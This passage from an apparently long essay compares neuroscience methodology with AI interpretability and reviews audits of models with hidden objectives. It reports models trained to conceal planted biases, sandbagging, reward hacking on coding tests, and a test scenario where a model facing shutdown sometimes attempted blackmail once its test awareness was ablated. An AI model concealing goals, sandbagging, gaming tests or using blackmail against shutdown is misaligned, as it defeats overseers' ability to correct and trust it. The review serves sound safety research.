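In another way, the worry is weaker for language models. Psychological terms developed independently of brain science, but language models learn from text in which people use those terms constantly. A model that represents which character in a novel is greedy can better predict what that character does next, so training favors some representation of greed. Representing greed is not the same as acting greedily, but the two can be connected. For example, OpenAI's researchers made a normal model misaligned by strengthening its feature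 for morally dubious characters. A human category can therefore match part of a model's mechanism, though this is not guaranteed.

Researchers can test whether a behavioral term refers to a single mechanism. Suppose they use "sycophancy" for three habits: praising poor work, accepting a user's wrong correction, and agreeing with the user's politics. If one mechanism is responsible for all three, ablating whatever produces the praise should reduce the other two as well. If only the praise declines, the term groups habits that look alike to people but have different causes. Buzsáki wants this kind of correction, but researchers could not make it without first measuring the three habits separately. His worry is a reason to revise behavioral terms after looking inside the network, but the behavioral work is still needed.

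Buzsáki also proposed a way to measure how badly a term fits. Researchers would predict each neuron's firing twice, once from the behavior, such as the animal's position, and once from the activity of many other neurons. The gap between the two predictions is the error in the behavioral description. In an artificial network, the second prediction can be perfect because the weights and the previous layer's activations determine every activation. The error is then the variation that the label fails to predict. If "the text is about France" accounts for 70% of the variation in a feature's activation over a large sample of texts, the error is 30%. Researchers could usefully publish this error with every label. But a low error would not prove that the model uses the feature, since even a neuron with no outgoing connections can have an accurate label.

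The advice to start from the brain also relies on anatomy. Buzsáki notes that nine times as many fibers run from the cortex to the thalamus as carry sensory information from the thalamus to the cortex. He thinks this fits poorly with the view that the brain takes an input, makes a decision and produces an output. A single run of a transformer, however, does go from input to output. The network does nothing until it receives a text, and signals then pass only from earlier layers to later ones. When a model writes a long answer, each word it produces becomes part of the next input, but that loop runs through text that researchers can read. Researchers who study transformers therefore have less reason than neuroscientists to distrust a description that begins with the task.

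### A receptor that separates memories

The philosopher John Bickle denies that anything is missing from a good intervention experiment. Bickle, De Sousa and Silva (2022), in *New research tools suggest a “levels-less” image of the behaving organism*, describe his earlier position, which he called ruthless reductionism. On that view, researchers intervene on smaller and smaller parts of the brain and track the effects on behavior. Talk of circuits or information processing may help them find the right molecules, but the explanation then runs directly from those molecules, through the anatomy, to the muscles.

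Bickle and colleagues give an example from experiments on how mice link memories. Mice explored one box and then, either five hours or seven days later, a second box. Two days after the second visit, they received a mild shock in the second box. The mice that had explored the boxes five hours apart later froze in both, although they had never been shocked in the first. Those that had explored them seven days apart froze only in the second. Neither group froze much in a box they had never seen, so the shock had not simply made them afraid of all boxes.

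Some hours after the first visit, a receptor called CCR5 becomes more active in the neurons that store the memory. When experimenters activated it early, with light, the mice did not link the two boxes even when the visits were only five hours apart. When they removed the receptor's gene, the mice linked boxes they had visited a week apart. Using miniature microscopes on the animals' heads, the experimenters recorded more than 300 neurons in each mouse and found that removing the receptor also extended the period in which the two memories shared more neurons. A drug that blocks CCR5, already approved for treating HIV, restored linking in middle-aged mice that had lost it.

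This is close to a full explanation, but it includes more than interventions and their effects. The researchers were testing a hypothesis about how memories become linked. The neurons that store an experience stay easily excited for some hours, so a second experience during that time is likely to recruit some of them. Recalling one memory then tends to reactivate the other. CCR5 ends this period by making the neurons less excitable. Someone could write a computer simulation from that description, as Krakauer's group demanded. The behavioral test also had to distinguish linked memories from general fear.

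Bickle's position relies on parts whose effects make sense by themselves. A biologist who has never heard of memory linking can learn something from a receptor that makes neurons less excitable, but nobody learns anything comparable from a single transformer weight of 0.3. The complete causal chain from weights to output is also already available for everything a model writes, because it is the list of multiplications and additions that the computer performed. If a causal chain down to the smallest parts were enough of an explanation, every open-weight model would already be fully explained. Bickle could answer that an explanation must pick out the parts that make a difference, but patching the supposed carry feature in Llama made a difference even though the model apparently did not use that feature to add.

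Intervening and tracking the effects therefore works better in networks than in mice, but the claim that this method is sufficient looks weaker. Bickle and colleagues have themselves moved away from ruthless reductionism, because changing parts one at a time can miss how they interact. They now want experimenters to observe molecules inside cells, cells inside networks, and networks inside the animal, all together. Researchers can do this more fully in a transformer than in any mouse. But Bickle and colleagues take neurons as given, whereas interpretability researchers still have to find out which directions in activation space to observe.

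### Heads without addresses

A neuroscientist who begins with the brain can draw on its anatomy and evolutionary history. The hippocampus is in much the same place in every rat, and neurons come in types that differ in shape, chemistry and connections. In *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement*, Cisek (2019) proposes building theories of behavior in the order in which brains evolved, starting with simple feedback control and adding each later change. He argues that this identifies the real categories of brain mechanism better than definitions from psychology do. Even so, he starts from a very general description of behavior, that of an animal controlling its interaction with the world.

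This reply loses the most in the move to transformers. In the standard design, every layer has the same plan and every attention head in a layer has the same form. A layer's heads read the same list of numbers x and add their results to it:

x_new = x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + hₙ(x)

A layer sums the outputs of its heads, so swapping the first and second heads along with their weights would not change the model's behavior. "The second head in layer five" therefore doesn't identify the same component across models the way "the hippocampus" identifies the same region across brains. In a model trained from another seed, the head with the same function may have a different number, or there may be no such head. Bali and colleagues therefore had to match heads by their attention patterns when they compared retrained models.

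Researchers do sort attention heads into types, such as those that copy earlier text, but only after training, by observing what the heads do. These types are therefore results of the analysis rather than a starting point for it. They may also be spurious, as the transistor types in the microprocessor study were.

Still, a model's design rules out some ways it could do a task before anyone runs it. To complete the sentence about Ana, Ben and the ticket, a model has to produce the next word at the last position, and the names are at earlier ones. MLP layers process each position separately and only attention heads move information between positions, so at least one head must carry something about the names forward. Similarly, a component in layer ten cannot influence layer five in the same run, so any step that layer five depends on must happen earlier. Neuroscientists seldom have constraints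 this strict, because brain areas usually send signals in both directions. But these constraints don't reveal which tasks a model does, since engineers use much the same design for text and images.

Models also have something like ancestry. Developers often make several models by further training copies of one base model, so each head in a copy descends from a particular head in the original. "The second head in layer five" then means the same thing in both models, at least at first. The transfer of a love of owls through lists of numbers depended on this shared ancestry. A researcher who has mapped a base model therefore has a reasonable first guess about the models trained from it, but she has to check it because components can change function during training, as they did in the circuit that identifies the indirect object.

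Models trained separately have no such link. If two of them contain similar neurons, neither inherited them, and the similarity is more like that between the wings of birds and insects, which evolved independently. It may indicate that the task or the data favors a certain solution, but it isn't homology. Researchers also can't assume that an untested model has similar neurons, whereas a biologist can expect a newly discovered mammal to have a hippocampus.

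### Cells that fire in one place

Some important discoveries began with recordings. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* mentions Hodgkin and Huxley's work on the action potential, the electrical pulse that neurons send, and Bliss and Lømo's work on long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of synapses. These discoveries barely weaken the behavior-first argument, because they explained processes in neurons, and Krakauer's group exempts such work from it.

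Place cells are a better counterexample. In 1971 O'Keefe and Dostrovsky reported that single neurons in a rat's hippocampus fire mainly when the rat is in one part of its enclosure. According to Buzsáki, experimenters could remove almost any landmark without changing the firing, as long as some landmarks remained, so the cells were not responding to one particular sight. Grid cells, which another group described in a neighboring region in 2005, are even more surprising. Each fires at many places that form a regular pattern of triangles across the floor, which no analysis of how rats run around would have suggested.

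But besides recording the cells, the experimenters had to let the rats move freely, track where they were, and plot the firing against position. The triangles became clear only in a large enclosure. The experimenters would not have found either kind of cell from a list of firing times in a motionless rat. Similarly, the waves in the addition network described earlier appear only when the rows of the weight matrix are in numerical order. In both cases, researchers needed to know which variable to plot against, but not how the animal or network used it.

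Discovery through recording also works well in artificial networks. Researchers can record every neuron without surgery and search millions of texts for whatever activates each one. Bushnaq and colleagues also decomposed a small language model without starting from a particular behavior. Researchers can copy the landmark test too. If a feature seems to represent France, they can remove "Paris" from a text, then "Lyon", then "French", and check that the feature stays active as long as some clue is left.

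Interpretation is the harder part. A researcher can make sense of a place cell by plotting its activity against the animal's position. Most neurons in a language model are polysemantic, so researchers have to construct features with tools whose results vary with the random seed. They also have to consider far more variables than a rat's position. Even the interpretation of place cells was open to argument. Buzsáki notes that three decades of experiments supported the theory that the hippocampus maps space, but that laboratories had mostly used similar test conditions, and a few found neurons that responded mainly to other things.

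### Lighter chess pieces

Doctors often use treatments they can't explain. Surgeons can relieve the tremor of Parkinson's disease by implanting electrodes that deliver pulses deep in the brain, but researchers still disagree about why this works. If the aim is to help patients, an account of the brain's algorithm may seem unnecessary.

Krakauer and colleagues anticipated the appeal to treatment with an example from chess. A child can't play because her pieces are too heavy to lift, so someone gives her lighter ones. The remedy works, but nobody understands chess any better. Parker (2022), in *Neurobiological reduction*, notes that reductionist assumptions have shaped ideas about the causes and treatment of mental illness, and have led to claims that drugs could enhance healthy brains. The chess example suggests caution about such reasoning, since a treatment can succeed without showing what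 caused the problem. Successful treatment therefore doesn't answer a claim about explanation, though it does show that people don't always need an explanation.

That matters more in AI, where developers often want a model to behave well whether or not they understand it. They already have remedies of this kind. For example, telling Anthropic's model in a prompt that cheating was acceptable greatly reduced its broader misalignment, and the developers could measure the benefit without knowing the algorithm behind the misalignment. Unlike surgeons, developers can also test a remedy on thousands of prompts, look for side effects and undo it completely.

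However, treating a disease without explaining it requires a symptom that the doctor can observe. Tremor is visible, and if it returns when the stimulator is off, the doctor knows that the stimulator was helping. A fault in a model may be rare or depend on an unknown trigger. A remedy might then remove the fault only in the situations that developers test, and the model would appear fixed. The better a developer's behavioral tests, the more she can rely on remedies she doesn't understand. This reply therefore makes behavioral work more important, though it gives little reason to study algorithms.

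### Both directions, and Niv's rejoinder

Poeppel and Adolfi take a middle position and want researchers to take evidence from behavior and from the brain equally seriously. They imagine two researchers studying the barn owl. One knows that the owl finds prey in the dark by sound and looks for the mechanism. The other knows only that the owl's brainstem has nerve fibers of different lengths and asks what they are for. Poeppel and Adolfi doubt that anyone would have measured the fibers so carefully without already suspecting what they were for.

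They find the same pattern in Buzsáki's writing and call it the "implementation sandwich". A description of neurons comes between two layers of psychology, one that says roughly what the neurons are for and another that interprets the details. For example, he carefully describes the physiology of sharp wave ripples, brief bursts of activity in the hippocampus, but then explains them as a way for the animal to explore its options and predict possible outcomes. Vilas and colleagues add a case from speech research. Scientists had long known which brain circuits process speech, but they understood the parts of those circuits better only after someone proposed the steps of the computation.

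The middle position, that neither internal nor behavioral evidence deserves automatic priority, also holds for artificial networks. It might look like a temporary compromise in neuroscience, where recordings are incomplete and nobody can study a brain without prior ideas about what animals do. Artificial networks remove the gaps in the recordings, but this doesn't justify ranking internal evidence above behavioral evidence, because both still have to be interpreted. A researcher can know that an activation is exactly 4.2 and still be wrong that it represents deception. She can also know exactly what the model wrote and still misinterpret it.

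The role of prior ideas is easier to test in AI than in neuroscience. The Breakout network that AI models translated into code looks like the best example of interpretation without prior ideas, but the models had learned a lot about programs and games in training. Ahmed's test with reordered image classes shows the influence of prior knowledge more clearly, because the AI model relied on the usual order. An automated reader of weights evidently relies on prior ideas too, and those ideas can be wrong for the network it is reading.

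Poeppel and Adolfi's middle position holds for artificial networks better than any other reply, partly because it is a weak claim that leaves open where a researcher should begin. They accept that starting from the brain can work and advise keeping options open, though they suggest that the balance may tilt toward behavior. This is much weaker than the last sentence of the 2017 paper, which Poeppel co-wrote. For artificial networks, the sensible order depends on the problem. A researcher who suspects a backdoor has reason to start with the weights, while one searching for deception has to start by defining it.

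Yael Niv would not give behavioral and neural research equal weight. In *The primacy of behavioral research for understanding the brain* (2021), she argues that purely behavioral research is essential for understanding the brain, especially its cognitive functions, and that funding bodies and some journals wrongly put neural data "on a pedestal". She replies to those who would start with neurons that a well-designed behavioral experiment can constrain theories of mechanism more tightly than many difficult and very expensive neural studies.

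The point about expense mostly doesn't apply to anyone who has a model's weights, because recording its activations adds little to the expense of running it. The point about constraint holds up better. For example, researchers can tell the clock and pizza algorithms apart from their output scores alone. But some explanations predict the same scores as well as the same answers, and only internal evidence can separate those. Niv's case is strongest for outsiders studying closed models, because well-designed behavioral experiments are the best evidence about mechanism they can get.

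| Reply | What it relies on | Does it carry over to transformers? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological terms may match no mechanism, so start from the brain | Terms older than brain science, and a brain that is active by itself | The warning does; the starting point only partly | No shared biology supports the terms, but models learn from text that uses them and are inactive without input |
| Intervening and tracking the effect is explanation enough | Parts, such as receptors, whose effects are informative by themselves | The method does; the claim does not | Single weights mean little, and an intervention can succeed when the explanation is false |
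| Anatomy, cell types and homology provide structure before behavior | Inherited parts that recur in known places | Mostly not | Heads in a layer are interchangeable, though the design and a shared base model give some guidance |
| Recordings can lead to discoveries | Cells whose activity follows something the experimenter can observe | Yes, with more checking | Recordings are complete, but most neurons respond to several things |
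| Treatments work without an algorithm | Symptoms that a doctor can observe | Yes, for faults that tests reveal | Rare or hidden faults may survive a remedy that seems to work |
| Research needs both directions | Prior ideas in all research, and no privileged kind of evidence | Yes | Exact activations still need interpretation |
| Rejoinder: behavioral research comes first | Costly neural data, and behavior that constrains theories | Partly | Internal data are cheap for those with the weights, but outsiders have only behavior |

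## Studies that compare behavioral and internal evidence on the same models

If starting from a network's internals is a good way to understand what it does, researchers who start there should sometimes find a disposition that nobody studying the model's behavior had named. They should then be able to predict how the model will act on new inputs better than researchers who spent the same effort on prompts and answers. Otherwise, the internal work only confirms what a few well-chosen prompts would have shown.

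Since 2025 researchers have run several comparisons that test parts of this. In most, they train a model to have a secret and ask an auditor, a person or another AI model, to find it. The researchers know the right answer, as they do with networks that have built-in circuits.

### Chocolate in the banana bread

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to believe that the reward models used in its training had a fixed set of biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate or answers that recommend bottled water. The model learned to satisfy these biases and to hide from users that it was doing so. The researchers then tested whether teams that did not know the objective could find it, either by only questioning the model or by also examining its internals. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026)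 reports that three of the four teams succeeded.

Because the teams did not know the answer, the exercise tested whether they could discover it, which most interpretability experiments don't test. But four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access helped, and nobody can repeat the game with people who have heard the answer. Anyone who reads the recipe can see the chocolate in banana bread, but it is harder to realize that the chocolate and the bottled water have a common cause.

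*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) later examined the same model with a tool called the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a set of activations makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later. The words "reward" and "bias" consistently appeared among the top 25 at the start of the model's responses, even for prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", where none of the biases could matter. They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. The logit lens, an older tool that decodes intermediate activations as if they came from the final layer, showed neither word.

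The objective therefore left an internal trace even where the model's answers gave no sign of it. However, Gurnee and colleagues already knew the objective and counted only these two words. An auditor who didn't know it would have found them in a list with "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and would have had to guess that they mattered. A good guess would have given her something to investigate, but it would not have shown her that the model adds chocolate to banana bread.

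They also tested the Anthropic model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Later safety training had made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved on longer coding tasks. On ordinary requests for code, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick", though less often after the safety training. This would have been a useful warning to a developer who had seen only the chat results. But the words had already appeared when the model had read documents about the cheats and had not yet been rewarded for using any. The lens may therefore partly show what a model has read about rather than what it is disposed to do.

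### Fifty-six models with secrets

To get results they could repeat, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. For each behavior, they combined two methods of training it in with two methods of training the model not to confess, which produced 56 models in total.

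The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one extra tool. At the end of each audit it wrote ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the hidden behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

Three of the tools let the agent choose the first words of the model's reply, have the model write the user's next message, or have it continue raw text without a conversation. In a second version of each tool, another AI model generates many varied prompts for the agent. The internal tools include sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, steering, and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations).

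| Tool added to ordinary chat | Evidence | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| None | Behavior | 35.5% |
| Raw text, with many generated prompts | Behavior | 58.0% |
| User's next message, with many generated prompts | Behavior | 53.2% |
| First words of the reply, with many generated prompts | Behavior | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, with prompts the agent writes itself | Behavior | 34.5% to 35.0% |
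| Records of automated test conversations | Behavior | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | Internals | 22.3% |

No internal tool performed nearly as well as the best behavioral tools. On the models that were easiest to audit, the internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model. Steering toward honesty did the most harm because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads.

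Still, one internal tool did help the agent find a disposition that it usually missed with chat alone. Some of the models argue against AI regulation when a user brings up specific legislation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 audits of one such model with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, because features related to regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. This is the first half of the test, finding a disposition that nobody had named. But the agent did better with activation oracles, which led to 14 successes, and with two of the behavioral tools, which led to 15 each.

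None of the internal tools helped with the models that praise only Anthropic's researchers. Three of these tools read activations from 50 general prompts, and a disposition that depends on who the user is may not show up in activations from prompts without that information. When the agent had such a model write the user's messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favoritism in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 audits of another.

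Evidence of either kind did not help when the agent failed to interpret it. One model writes code that passes only the known tests for a problem. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Another model becomes more and more enthusiastic as a conversation continues. Written summaries of its conversations described this, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. A more capable agent might do better with the same tools, so the scores reflect both how informative the tools were and how well Haiku 4.5 used them.

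### Recovering the training data

The most successful behavioral tools seem to work by getting the model to reproduce what it was trained on. Half of the 56 models were trained on 40,000 invented documents that described the hidden behavior. The agent succeeded in more than 80% of audits of these models when it had them continue raw text, using many generated prompts. The other models were trained on conversations that demonstrated the behavior without naming it. For these models, the gains were modest and mostly disappeared after the stronger training against confession. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

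Internal tools can also help identify what a model was trained on. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues (2025), in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after further training. The agent inferred the subject of the training data significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. This result clearly favors internal evidence, but the method required the weights of both the earlier and later models.

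An auditor with the weights may therefore succeed because she has found an indirect way to read the training data. To test this, researchers would need four groups of auditors, given the weights, the data, both or neither. If auditors with both did no better than those with the data alone, the weights would have helped only by revealing the data. AuditBench does not include this comparison, because no agent received the data. Whether the weights add anything beyond the data probably depends on the behavior. An auditor would need to read only a few of the 40,000 documents to identify the behavior they taught, but would learn nothing about the love of owls from reading the lists of numbers that transmitted it.

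How researchers plant a behavior also affects how easy it is to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of 163 models with planted biases. Among models with a gender bias, the Jacobian lens revealed less about the bias in those that had kept more of the original model's conversational quality (a correlation of −0.40). If this holds more widely, tools will look better on clumsily altered models than on realistic ones. The pattern is not simple, though, because among models with a race bias, the lens revealed more in those that were more accurate on their training task (0.49).

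The hardest planted behavior so far may be sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. Sheshadri and colleagues report that access to behavior alone was not enough to identify the sandbagging models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). The study gives only limited support for looking inside, because Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders and several other promising methods only after the auditors had learned which models were sandbagging. They warn that success under those conditions is not strong evidence that the methods would have worked in the game. They also had only ten models and one team of auditors, so they could not estimate detection rates.

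### Behavior that nobody planted

Developers worry mostly about dispositions that arise on their own. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested internal tools on this kind of behavior. They collected tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and had a model answer each one 30 times. An AI investigator picked out surprising answers, then edited the prompts to see what made the behavior more or less common.

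One case concerned a random-number function in a short computer program. The function multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down and adds its second input, so inputs of 10 and 2 give whole numbers from 2 to 11. The programmer had named the inputs "max" and "min", and in 26 of 30 answers Google's Gemma-3-27B wrongly said that the results ran only up to about the first input. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b" without changing the calculation, the model made this error in 1 of 30 answers. It had evidently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

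Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test prediction, the second half of the test described above. They showed another AI model a conversation and a proposed edit and asked how likely the edit was to change the behavior. The edit had changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points in the true cases and by no more than 15 in the false ones. The false cases were also plausible, because the investigator had thought each edit worth trying.

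Some predictors had only the conversation. Others could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary sentences. None of the three tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models, for predictors from three companies, and after an AI agent spent a night looking for better ways to use the tools.

The tools' output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behavior itself, but it hardly ever connected the two. For edits that did change the behavior, the natural-language autoencoder's output included a causal claim linking them in only 0.6% of cases. In the example above, learning that the model represents "maximum" and "range of results" would not help much, because anyone who reads the prompt and the answer can see that both are there.

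Karvonen and colleagues think the same tools do better on planted behavior because its cause is easier to spot. A model trained to keep a secret word may represent that word even while processing an unrelated prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever is out of place. When a behavior arises naturally, its cause is often an ordinary part of the prompt, which doesn't stand out. If this explanation is right, success at finding planted secrets is weak evidence that a tool can explain ordinary behavior.

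Their test has limits that favor behavioral evidence. They chose behaviors by reading answers and identified causes by editing prompts, so every cause in the test was one that behavioral experiments can reveal. They also excluded activation patching and all other interventions, because intervening would be close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. Patching is much better suited to identifying causes than reading activations is. The result is therefore evidence against three tools for reading activations, but it doesn't show what a researcher could predict from the weights or from a circuit.

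AuditBench tests whether auditors can find a disposition, and Karvonen and colleagues test whether predictors can anticipate its effects. A study that combined the two would have one team search an ordinary model's internals without being told what to look for, and another search its behavior. Both would write down predictions of the model's behavior on new prompts before anyone ran them. None of these studies does this for behavior that arose naturally.

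### Rhymes and sums

Some of the best-known internal findings concern how a model does something rather than whether it is hiding something. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) used attribution graphs to study cases such as rhyming and addition. Such studies raise the question of what the researchers had decided to explain before they looked inside the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the search for a mechanism typically begins with a phenomenon that calls for explanation, and that behavior can keep constraining the search afterwards, for example through the kinds of mistake a system makes.

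Rhyming fits the first part of this description. In a later example, an Anthropic model wrote a couplet in which a man sees a carrot and has "to grab it", and his hunger is "like a starving rabbit". The model could have written the second line word by word and looked for a rhyme at the end, or it could have picked "rabbit" in advance and written toward it. Internal evidence supports the second account, because by the end of the first line the model already represented a candidate for the last word of the second. The researchers had chosen the behavior beforehand, but they didn't need to study it in detail because rhyming couplets are familiar.

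Karvonen and colleagues asked whether anyone needed internal tools to think of this explanation. They took four cases in which other researchers had used a natural-language autoencoder to find the cause of a behavior. For each case, they described only the behavior to two older Claude models and asked each model ten times for its five best guesses at the cause. In every case, the reported cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. For the couplet, planning ahead was Claude Opus 4.1's first guess in 2 of 10 attempts and Opus 4.5's in 7 of 10.

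The models were trained before the paper on natural-language autoencoders appeared, so they could not have learned its answers in training. But they might have learned about planning in rhymes from the 2025 work, so the couplet is the least convincing of the four cases. In another case, a model answered an English message in Russian. The reported cause was faulty training data in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Opus 4.1 gave this as its first guess in 9 of 10 attempts, and a developer could check the guess by searching the data.

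Even a correct guess about how a model works needs evidence to confirm it. It is easy to guess either that a model plans its rhymes or that it finds them at the last moment, and internal evidence is a good way to decide between the two. But Karvonen and colleagues also tried to decide between plausible explanations, and their three tools did not help.

Research on addition makes a stronger case for examining a model's internals. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache with colleagues, cites Anthropic's finding that a model's account of how it added two numbers has little to do with how it reached the answer. Anthropic's researchers had again chosen the behavior first, but this time the internal evidence showed that the model's own explanation, which is a kind of behavioral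 evidence, was wrong.

Models, like people, invent explanations for their own choices, and behavioral experiments can expose this in both. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own answers and each other's. Each model predicted its own answers only as well as the other model did. A model therefore seems to have no special knowledge of its own workings, at least for making these predictions. The experiment required no theory of what happens inside the models.

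### Searching for what a model could say

The 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues looks more like research that starts from internals. They looked for activations that a model could put into words if asked, whether or not it mentioned them, rather than trying to explain a particular behavior such as rhyming or adding.

The Jacobian lens finds these activations in three steps. Write h for the activations at some layer and h_final for those at the last layer, either at the same word or at a later one. The researchers first calculate how a small change in h would change h_final, which gives a table of numbers called a Jacobian. They then average this table over many positions in 1,000 texts:

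J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Finally, they multiply the activations they want to read by J and use the weights that normally produce the model's output to turn the result into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are the readout.

The averaging matters because an activation can promote a word in one text for reasons specific to that text. Suppose a direction raises the score of "Spanish" by 2 when someone has asked for the name of a language and has no effect in other texts. Its average effect will be close to zero. A direction that raises the score a little in most texts will have a higher average, and is a better candidate for how the model generally represents Spanish as something it could mention.

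Gurnee and colleagues then found that the model also uses these representations to reason. In one experiment, a model read a passage in Spanish, and they replaced its representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when asked for the currency used before the euro, it answered with the franc instead of the peseta. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Nobody would have found that naming a language and writing in it can be separated by watching an unaltered model, because it does both correctly.

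The paper gives mixed support to the behavior-first argument. The researchers did not need a detailed analysis of how the model behaves. But the property they searched for, being available for report, is defined by what a system can do, and they took it from global workspace theory. According to that theory, people are conscious of whatever information the brain makes available to many of its processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, say the method was built to capture reportability. The researchers therefore knew what to look for from decades of experiments on what people can and cannot report, much as Poeppel and Adolfi would expect.

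The lens can identify only concepts that have a single token in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" (a hidden instruction in a text that the model reads) shows up as two unrelated words. It does not show how concepts relate to each other, and the researchers cannot make sense of some of its readouts. It might also miss a disposition that the model acts on automatically, without representing it in a form it could report.

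### Models that recognize a test

The discussion so far relies on the assumption that a model behaves in tests much as it does elsewhere. This may not hold if the model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Better behavioral experiments don't automatically solve the problem, because the model may recognize those as tests too.

Gurnee and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a well-known scenario. The model works as an email assistant and receives information that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that day. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, which would normally suggest a true rate below about 1.7%. But in 71% of the runs, its reasoning included a statement that the situation was a test.

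The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still processing the emails. Gurnee and colleagues listed such words and ablated the corresponding directions in the middle layers. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). In most runs it still refused, often giving the reason that blackmail is wrong. Its refusals therefore depended partly, but not mainly, on recognizing the test.

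This is the strongest case here for combining internal and behavioral evidence, because more runs of the original test would all have had the same bias. However, researchers before Gurnee and colleagues had designed the scenario because they already suspected that models might resort to blackmail, and the model's own words had already shown that it recognized the test. The internal work was needed to find out what that recognition changed. Even then, the result was a count of blackmail attempts, which is behavioral evidence. Removing words such as "experiment" and "simulation" may also have affected the model's reasoning in other ways, so 7% is not a reliable estimate of how often it would attempt blackmail in a real office.

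A model that recognizes a test without saying so is a harder problem. To detect this, Gurnee and colleagues turned the lens into a score for each position in a text:

score = average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" − average log-probability of 100 unrelated words

The unrelated words are ordinary nouns such as "guitar", and the researchers average the score over the middle layers. They checked the score on Claude Opus 4.6. Steering the model toward treating a situation as a test raised the score in all six sets of tests, and steering it the other way lowered the score. When they rewrote test prompts to look more like real use, the average score fell in all eleven sets, and the drop was statistically significant in eight. Of 16 standard evaluations, 12 scored higher than real coding sessions inside Anthropic and 10 scored higher than real conversations there.

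These checks suggest that the score tracks something related to evaluation awareness, but it is too crude to judge single cases. Gurnee and colleagues compared it with a natural-language autoencoder, which had flagged silent awareness at 198 of about 94,000 positions. A randomly chosen flagged position had an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen unflagged one. A threshold consistent with this figure could catch three quarters of the flagged positions and a quarter of the others, which would be about 150 flagged positions and more than 23,000 unflagged ones.

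A high score also doesn't show that awareness affected what the model did. Hu and colleagues cite language models that represent linguistic properties their task does not require, and a model might also represent "this could be fictional" but act as it would have without that representation. The blackmail experiment could test this because it removed the representation and measured how the model then behaved.

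Researchers rarely have such a check when they most need one. Karvonen and colleagues point out that Anthropic, in its reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and Claude Mythos 5 in 2026, used internal tools to look for unspoken evaluation awareness, where nobody knows the right answer, and mostly hedged about how far to trust the results. Different tools can also disagree. For the English message answered in Russian, the natural-language autoencoder indicated that the model took the user for a Russian speaker from the start, but the Jacobian lens showed nothing specifically Russian until the user mentioned vodka. A researcher could cut the message off before that word and repeatedly ask the model what the user's first language is. If it often answered Russian, that would support the autoencoder's result. Otherwise the question would stay open, because a model may represent something it cannot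 report.
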